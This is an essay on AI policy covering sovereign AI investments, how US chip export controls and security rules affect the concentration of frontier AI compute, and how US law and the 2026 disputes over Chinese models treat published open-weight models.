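CNAS's updated index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, contains 184 projects. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 per cent. These shares are rough because the totals combine money already spent with plans that may never go ahead, so one very large announcement can move a country to the top of the list.

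The figures on foreign partners are probably more reliable because they don't depend on budgets. The share of projects with a disclosed foreign partner fell from about 69 per cent in April to 63 per cent in August, because about half of the projects added since January had none. American companies take part in four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner, or about half of all projects. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the computing projects. Some projects that appear independent may have undisclosed foreign partners, since governments don't have to name their suppliers.

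### Chokepoints and the GPS precedent

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why governments fear this kind of dependence. Global networks for money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from the traffic that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or cut off an opponent, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Their examples include SWIFT, the message system banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

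Chips and closed models fit this theory well, because many countries get them from a handful of American companies. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was a clear use of a chokepoint, and it affected allies as well as rivals. Data centres must also investigate who owns their customers, which gives the US government information, though less complete than what the payment system provides.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a workshop held five days after the order, reports that the main foreign reaction was fear of an American "kill switch". The memo argues that most governments don't expect to make everything themselves. They want enough choice to act in their own interests, so they combine guaranteed access to foreign systems with some capacity at home. Some also look for leverage, such as minerals, cheap energy or a large market. Such leverage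 may work only once, because a supplier that has suffered from it will look for alternatives. The same reasoning applies to American leverage, but CNAS's data end in June, so they can't yet show whether the order led governments to start more projects.

Satellite navigation is an encouraging precedent. The US military runs GPS and, until May 2000, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The EU spent more than €10 billion on its own system, Galileo, which is under civilian control and launched its first services in 2016. Most new phones now use both. Europe became less dependent on GPS without replacing it, and an American decision to restrict the signal would do much less harm today than in 2000.

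AI is harder to duplicate in this way. A navigation system that is accurate enough stays useful for years, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They think smaller states can realistically control their own data, their rules and how models run, but can't train new models as fast as the leaders. Galileo's satellites also broadcast without anyone's permission, whereas a national data centre needs new American chips every few years. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) similarly argues that countries building "sovereign" systems with American help decide how to configure them, but the chips, cloud software and leading models remain under American control.

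In April 2026 the US government opened the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of American companies compete for federal support to sell complete packages of AI technology abroad, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). American public money therefore helps to sell systems that other governments fear depending on.

### Who gains from public money

The growing number of countries with sovereign AI projects supports the view that public money spreads capability. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 67 countries with at least one project, up from 16 in 2023. The ten that joined in the first half of 2026 are all lower- or middle-income countries, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay. Small sums can make a difference in such places. For example, the University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for AI servers,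 which it plans to share with other African institutions and about 300 users by the third year.

Public money has also paid for models that anyone can use. South Korea's government supported A.X K1, which a group led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained from scratch and released with open weights. The company bought the chips itself. The model uses about 33 billion parameters for each token and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, so its initial training took roughly:

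6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

The highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than 450 times as much. CNAS finds that all the national models trained from scratch are far behind the leading ones, though some do particular jobs well. The spread is also shallow, as 40 per cent of the countries in its figures have only one project.

The largest sums mostly strengthen companies that were already ahead. Stargate UAE will serve OpenAI, and nearly half of the national computing projects buy from Nvidia. Even Europe's plans are much smaller than Abu Dhabi's. If the seven European gigafactories open with a combined minimum of 600,000 chips, each matching Nvidia's B200, they will have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than Epoch AI projects for the first phase in Abu Dhabi alone. The gap may be smaller because the European sites will probably buy newer chips, but those chips will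 be split among seven locations.

Public money reduces the cost or risk of building more data centres, and the companies best placed to use it are those that can already promise to fill a huge site. A university that needs 64 chips can't offer a builder a comparable commitment. But OpenAI and its competitors would have built large data centres without Gulf money, so the full cost of Stargate UAE doesn't measure how much the Emirati state has added to their lead.

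The terms of access can correct some of this. Free time on the EU's share of a gigafactory would be worth far more to a small laboratory than to Microsoft. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* suggests that the EU's existing, smaller AI Factories give preference to applicants with open approaches. It also proposes that public bodies buy more from European developers of open-weight models, which would give those developers an income without a direct subsidy. It advises against a general duty to buy open models, because closed ones will often be better and a poor public service would discredit the policy.

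## Whether security controls concentrate frontier development

Most public money for AI has gone to companies that were already ahead, and chip licences and security clearances may favour the same companies. But frontier AI costs so much that few organisations could develop it even without government controls, so the controls matter here only if they add to the concentration that cost already causes.

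### Measuring concentration

Concentration can mean that a few countries or companies hold most of the compute, that only a few developers build frontier models, or that all frontier developers are in a few countries.

A common estimate, used by CNAS, is that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the compute for frontier AI. It comes from Epoch AI data for May 2025, when the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China had 15 per cent. The estimate is rough because the data cover only about 10 to 20 per cent of global cluster performance, as the website *US vs China* notes. Epoch AI's newer method uses customs records, since companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then ship them abroad. By that method, the two countries have received about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, with 72 per cent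 going to the United States and 10 per cent to China.

The American share is rising and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch AI data. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips, but many are less powerful, so its share of computing power is much lower.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it to others. Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute the largest frontier developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

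| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total for all AI chips then in operation at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long new chips take to install. The five developers therefore used between 38 and 51 per cent of this capacity. The rest served other developers, scientific models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

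That share is likely to grow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI works through an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of world compute and keep growing at OpenAI's rate, so that their share rises by a third each year:

after 2.5 years: 20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41%

after 5 years: 20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%

This is more an illustration than a forecast, because the two companies could not keep quadrupling once they used most of the world's chips unless chip production grew much faster than it does now.

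The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. The table suggests five, although Epoch AI warns that the companies with the most compute don't necessarily have the best models. If a lag of six to nine months is allowed, several Chinese companies also count. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

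Only the United States and China are at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that all fifty top-ranked foundation models come from these two countries. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that they also account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Other governments are also building models. CNAS counted 21 national projects training models from scratch in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, but none competes with the leaders.

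### Countries with training chips, inference chips or neither

In 2024, Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins grouped countries by the chips that public cloud companies offer in each. "Compute North" countries have chips suitable for training advanced models, "Compute South" countries have chips suited only to inference, and "Compute Desert" countries have no AI chips in public clouds.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) summarises a count of public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that each serve one area. Only 39 countries had a region, and only 30 had one with GPUs. China and the United States had 49 GPU regions between them, while the other 28 countries had 52, an average of fewer than two each. Most of the world's countries therefore had no GPU region.

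The count leaves out private data centres and national supercomputers, and it treats a small region the same as a large one. It also measures where the chips are, not who controls them. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to Oxford research cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A country can therefore belong to the Compute North because an American company built a data centre there, and lose that status if the company can't get a licence for new chips.

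Inference is becoming much cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford figures in which the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Countries in the Compute South can therefore do more each year with the chips they have. But training a leading model is getting more expensive, so cheaper inference doesn't move a country into the Compute North.

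### The argument

The case that security controls concentrate frontier AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier work needs chips, skilled people and capital that few organisations can obtain.
2. Security controls steer all three towards countries and companies that the state trusts.
3. Large, established companies win that trust more easily than small or new ones.
4. Controls therefore make frontier AI more concentrated than cost alone would.

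Whether security controls concentrate frontier development depends on how the real world compares with a hypothetical one that has the same costs but no controls. Current concentration figures can't settle this by themselves, since they would be high in both.

### How much cost explains

Epoch AI's estimates, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, cover the chips and energy used in the final training run of leading models. This cost has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a run costs $100 million today, the same rates give the following cost in three years:

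$100 million × 2.4³ ≈ $1.4 billion

$100 million × 3.5³ ≈ $4.3 billion

Export controls play no part in this increase, which began before the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of development costs. A newcomer also has few suppliers to choose from. Stanford HAI (2026) estimates that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute and that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

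Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford figures that *US vs China* reproduces. This 23-fold difference exaggerates the gap, because private investment excludes state funds, which matter more in China. The figures also exclude the even larger sums that big companies spend from their own revenue. The Carnegie Endowment reported in June that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and that companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion. By comparison, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings.

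Successful developers also have more money to spend on compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. GPU rental prices, which smaller developers also pay, rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Epoch AI thinks the most likely reason is demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

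America's allies offer a rough test of what happens without chip controls. Companies in Germany, France and Japan have been almost free to buy American AI chips throughout, so restrictions on chips can't explain why these countries have no developer at the frontier. All three have strong universities and used to be leaders in supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that they played only marginal roles in AI clusters by May 2025. It attributed the change mainly to the dominance of large American technology companies.

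A rich American newcomer could still enter frontier development while the chip controls were in force. Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023, after the controls began, and by the end of 2025 it had the fifth-largest supply of compute. Few founders, however, can raise enough money to do the same.

High costs limit who can build the best models at any given time, but many more organisations can build models as good as those of a few years earlier. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, work that needs $100 million of compute today would need about $4.4 million in three years, after 4.5 halvings.

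### How far chip controls slowed Chinese laboratories

China is the best test of whether controls change who gets compute. It has large technology companies, many AI researchers and a government that pays for chips, but it faces some of the strictest American rules. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which was the world's largest AI data centre by November 2026.

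Chinese companies would have less compute even without the controls, because they spend less. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for them. It also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together, these two estimates give a gap close to Wang's:

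4 (difference in spending) × 1.6 (difference in price) = 6.4

If Chinese companies could buy at the lower price and spent the same amount, the gap would shrink from 6.4-fold to fourfold. By this estimate, lower spending explains more of the gap than the controls do. But the controls may also reduce spending, since companies can't spend money on chips they are unable to buy. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) reports that Chinese technology founders name the controls, rather than a lack of money or engineers, as their main obstacle. Brookings says both the controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese start-ups back. The controls therefore probably have a larger effect than the price difference alone suggests.

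The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and AI Futures Project expects China to stay three to six months behind. Anthropic's best model led its closest Chinese rival by only 2.7 per cent in Stanford's widely quoted 2026 figures, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. *US vs China* puts the American lead in early 2023 at 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points.

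The Stanford comparison uses Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Such votes are a poor guide to difficult work, because two models can answer everyday questions equally well and still differ on a long task. In the British and American test on a simulated corporate network, the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 succeeded once. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. This is only one test in one field, but it suggests that the Arena scores understate the American lead.

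The controls had large holes, so the narrowing of the gap since 2023 doesn't prove that they failed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips enabled the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. RAND estimates that chips from TSMC's illicit production gave China the equivalent of another million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers also brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories could do under controls that worked as intended.

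Critics of the controls draw a different lesson from DeepSeek, which is that the controls help create competitors who need less hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms now let developers improve their models without the most advanced chips, and that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the shortage. Some of this is surely right, since scarcity gives engineers a strong reason to save compute. But American laboratories can use the same methods, many of which DeepSeek published, on far more chips. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* takes a middle position, arguing that controls still cause costs and delays but no longer decide which country leads.

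The other main criticism is that controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. FDD replies that China began its drive for self-sufficiency long before the controls, with a national chip fund in 2014 and the "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. The controls therefore did not start the effort, but they may have strengthened it. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to consider Huawei, even if it would otherwise have ignored it.

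Chinese chips appear to be starting to replace Western ones. They already run popular models and are beginning to power training, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. But Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for several more years.

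Controls may have sped up the shift to domestic chips, but Chinese manufacturers still make far too few to replace the chips China can't buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, which American rules also restrict. Nvidia has about 73 times as much of this memory in usable form as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but by then Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

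A change in licensing would have a much faster effect. CFR calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more compute than China could produce itself until at least 2028. Those chips would have the processing power of three million H100s. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s in total at the end of 2025, so the sale would more than double its supply.

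The November 2026 rule on remote access may slow Chinese laboratories further. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reports that Z.AI's next major model, GLM-5.5, may slip from November to 2027, and that Moonshot AI may wait 12 months or longer between major models instead of about six. These predictions were made within weeks of the rule, and a company can delay a model for other reasons.

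Chip controls may also influence where people work. Wang writes that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because laboratories there have more compute. But access to compute has not been enough to sustain overall migration. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in 2025 alone.

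### Compliance costs and the charge of regulatory capture

A fixed cost matters more to a small company than to a large one. If a safety team and an outside audit cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), that would equal 0.02 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, but 20 per cent of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million a year.

Six companies currently pay such costs under the White House accord of September 2026, in which they voluntarily promised President Trump that they would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They have until 31 December to do both, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

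Apart from Nvidia, the signatories are the five companies behind the frontier developers with the most compute. The accord therefore puts the cost on those best able to pay it, and a start-up that hasn't signed has no obligations under it. The accord could still become a barrier later if government agencies or large customers began to demand the same audits from every supplier. Small developers would then have to meet standards written for much larger companies, while the six signatories would already have working safety teams and auditors who knew their systems.

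In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for frontier laboratories with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves an industry's established companies at the expense of the public or newcomers.

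Anthropic has an interest in such rules. It already employs people to test its models, so it would have less to change than a company that doesn't. It also campaigns for controls that would weaken foreign competitors. In its scenarios for 2028, it urges policymakers to restrict Chinese laboratories' access to compute and to stop them distilling American models. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. In most industries, an agreement among competitors to slow down would look suspicious.

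The proposal's terms are a good reply to the charge. The law would apply to frontier laboratories, so an ordinary start-up would not need evaluators or permission to train. The waiting period would set the leaders back most, because they have much stronger models to use. If the American lead over China is six to nine months, a 90-day wait could use up a third to a half of it. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to propose this.

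Parrack argues that the leaders could wait without falling behind, because a large advantage in compute lets them run more experiments and more automated researchers at once. That advantage depends partly on the chip controls. A company that supports waiting at home therefore has another reason to support strict controls abroad, whether its motive is safety or profit.

A newcomer could probably afford the compliance costs once it reached the frontier. If a training run costs $1 billion, $50 million of compliance adds only 5 per cent. Official discretion could be a bigger obstacle, because a government that can block training or choose a model's first users can delay a small company until its money runs out, while a large one can live on revenue from its older products. But size doesn't guarantee official trust. The Commerce Department kept Anthropic's two best models off the market for 18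 days, even though Anthropic was one of the largest developers and had taken part in pre-release testing.

### How well the argument holds

Very strong evidence supports the first premise, that frontier work needs resources few can obtain. Germany, France and Japan show that cost and the size of American companies can keep a country away from the frontier even without controls. These barriers limit how much controls can add to the concentration of frontier development.

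The evidence that security controls steer resources towards trusted countries is good for chips but thinner for people and capital. Chinese laboratories have less compute than they would without the controls, although smuggling and gaps in the rules have reduced the effect. Clearances exclude most foreigners from some work, and public money often goes to the leading companies, but nobody has measured how much either changes the number of frontier developers.

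The premise about trust is the weakest. Large companies can handle secret tests, long waits and audits more easily than small ones, and they get earlier access to officials. But they also bear most of the current compliance costs, and the government has treated some of them as security risks.

Whether the controls concentrate compute depends on whether the measure is the US share or the combined share of the United States and China. If Chinese companies could buy 1.6 times as much compute for the same money, China's share of world compute would rise from 10 to 16 per cent. If the extra chips came from American buyers, the US share would fall from 72 to 66 per cent and the combined share would stay at 82 per cent. On this estimate, the controls raise the US share by lowering China's, but they do little to explain why the two countries together have so much of the world's compute.

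Controls have so far shown little sign of reducing the number of frontier developers within the United States, but they could still reduce the number worldwide. If the remote-access rule does double the time between Moonshot AI's major models, Moonshot, now months behind the leaders, could soon be more than a year behind.

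## How US law and policy treat published weights

The chip rules may delay Moonshot AI's next model, but no US export rule restricts the weights the company has already published. An American needs no licence to download Kimi K3, alter it and send a copy to a colleague in Brazil. This follows from a principle of export law much older than AI.

### The published exclusion

Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, unclassified technology or software is outside BIS's control once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is enough, as is placing it in a public library, selling it by open subscription or handing it out at a conference that anyone can attend. A developer that gives its weights only to approved researchers has not published them. Weights released under a licence that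 forbids users to pass them on would probably not count as published either.

BIS wrote the exclusion for published material and can make exceptions to it. It keeps some published encryption software under control until the publisher notifies the government. Since 2020 it has also controlled certain ready-to-print 3D files for gun parts when people post them online. BIS could make a similar exception for some model weights.

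The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled model weights under 4E091, but the control did not cover open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. It also did not cover closed models above the compute threshold if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model. A foreign buyer who could not get one of these closed models could have downloaded the more powerful open one instead.

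This last exemption made the scope of the control depend on other companies' releases. For example, a developer that had trained a closed model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and needed a licence to copy the weights abroad would no longer have needed one if a competitor published a stronger model. A Chinese release could presumably have removed the licence requirement for an American model.

When BIS issued the rule, it reasoned that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones and that publication let many more people experiment and build useful applications. It judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a more practical reason, which is that nobody can contain the spread of weights after publication.

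BIS's reasoning becomes less convincing as open models improve. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the frontier. The practical reason holds no matter how good the models become.

Another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had studied the question in 2024. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* discusses several possible restrictions, including staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually while it studies the effects, and government approval of a model's licence before release. Supporters thought restrictions could make it harder to use models trained on biological data to design weapons. NTIA recommended no restrictions at that time, but wanted the government to monitor the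 risks and be ready to act.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further by promoting open models. It left the decision to publish with the developer and called for federal support, including better access to computing power for researchers. The administration saw "geostrategic value" in foreign businesses and universities adopting American models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that governments promoting open models have done little about the risks.

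### Five kinds of restriction

A "ban on open models" could mean that a government restricts the first publication of weights, the hosting of copies, downloading, the domestic use of foreign models, or its own purchases.

| Restriction | Main legal power | Whom it would bind | Effect once copies are abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | Export control law | Mostly American developers | None on those copies; it can only stop later releases |
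| Hosting | Technology supply-chain rules; sanctions | US model libraries and cloud companies | Foreign hosts can continue |
| Downloading | The same powers, or a new law | Everyone in the United States | Very hard to enforce, even at home |
| Domestic use of foreign models | The same powers, or a new law | US companies and individuals | Enforceable mainly against large companies |
| Government purchase | Procurement law | Agencies and their contractors | Enforceable, wherever other copies are |

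Before publication, an open model is a file on its developer's servers, and BIS could require a licence by letter, as it did for Anthropic. An American developer would have to obey. Cremean (2026) reads section 4817(b) of the Export Control Reform Act as authority to extend US export jurisdiction to foreign countries, but even if US law claimed to cover a Chinese developer, that developer probably would not obey and could still upload the file.

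Controls on publication would therefore fall mainly on American open models. According to an essay in Just Security, developers would have to check each user's identity, which would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only "at the right chokepoints". Chip supply is probably the best chokepoint for foreign models, because a shortage can delay the next model whether or not its developer plans to publish it. Hosting may be another. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) notes that most users get weights from a library such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. US law can reach all of these companies.

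A 2019 executive order gives the Commerce Department a way to restrict hosting by letting it prohibit deals in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China. In 2025 the administration considered a milder measure, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Few hosts would have accepted that risk, so the effect might have been close to a ban.

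A hosting ban would matter most for the largest models. A small model runs on a laptop, but most users of Kimi K3 have to rent the machines it needs. Some could move to foreign hosts. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only "legitimate American companies and researchers". He is probably right about determined attackers, who need only one copy. A ban could still deter ordinary businesses, whose auditors might find an illegal download.

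The Commerce Department used the same supply-chain power in 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It banned new US sales and, later, updates, but people could legally keep using the software. The ban worked partly because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Downloaded weights, however, keep working without updates, and there may be no sale to prohibit.

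Putting an AI developer on the Entity List makes it harder for the developer to buy chips and software, but Americans can still use the models it has published. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the authority to restrict exports, reexports and transfers to people on the list, as set out in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). An American who downloads a listed developer's model is receiving something from the developer, not exporting to it. BIS put Z.AI, then called Zhipu AI, on the list in January 2025. Eighteen months later, Uren reports, the American company Hugging Face ran Z.AI's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to investigate a cyberattack.

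Treasury sanctions could go further, because they can bar Americans from all dealings with a company. But the sanctions statute's exemption for "informational materials" might cover published weights.

Government purchases are the easiest to control. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill of October 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern". It would also cover software built on those models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). The Senate's draft defence bill would direct the Pentagon to ban models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The ban would extend to "derivative models" made from a banned model by further training, compression, merging or distillation. An agency can enforce such rules through its contracts, although it may struggle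 to prove that a supplier's model was derived from a Chinese one.

### The dispute over Chinese models in July 2026

American complaints about copying began before Kimi K3. In April 2026 the White House promised to help developers share information and detect unauthorised extraction from their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

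Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) notes that independent measures put it within one generation of the leading American models. According to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July and said Entity List designations were also possible. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". The White House also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. According to Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

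Distillation may explain only part of Kimi K3's quality. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that it could not "be explained away by distillation". His view is somewhat more credible because OpenAI had accused Chinese laboratories of copying.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a *New York Times* investigation into the government's internal debate. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on national-security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against them.

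Each side had a commercial interest. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and were preparing to list on the stock market, while free Chinese models put pressure on their prices. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". These interests are a good reason to ask both sides for evidence, though they don't show which side was right about security.

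On 24 July a large group of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google, published a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They argued that open weights let organisations choose the right model for each task, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They accepted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The newly formed Little Tech Association also campaigned alongside Nvidia for open models.

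The signatories include OpenAI but not Anthropic. OpenAI's signature is compatible with its reported lobbying, despite the apparent conflict. The letter defends distillation as an ordinary technique but supports "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction, so a company could sign it and still want the government to punish Moonshot. OpenAI told the *Times* that both open and closed models have a role and that progress in China was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment.

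After the protests, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. According to Zhou, by 15 October it had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation or issued a general policy on the practice. Companies had meanwhile strengthened their own defences. Anthropic said new measures had reduced the amount of reasoning text others could extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. David Sacks suggested such defences might make government action less necessary.

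BIS did list seven companies in November, but for a different reason. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, without saying that any had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. The seven include Megaspeed, the Singapore company that officials had suspected of passing chips to China, and a firm that ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies as a subsidiary of Alibaba. The listing does not restrict Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. American businesses can apparently still download, host and build on Chinese models, although the procurement bills could change this for companies that sell to the government.

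### The exemption from pre-release review

The administration finished its voluntary review framework soon after the dispute. The text is secret, but Axios reports that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. It is less clear whether an American developer could, or should, submit an open model before release. The Center for American Progress says the framework covers models that match or exceed today's most advanced systems. A leading open model could be capable enough to qualify.

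One argument for exempting open models is that a government review would delay American developers but not their Chinese competitors. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because Chinese laboratories have no reason to seek Washington's approval. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the administration fears a "closed AI oligopoly" more than it fears competition from Chinese models.

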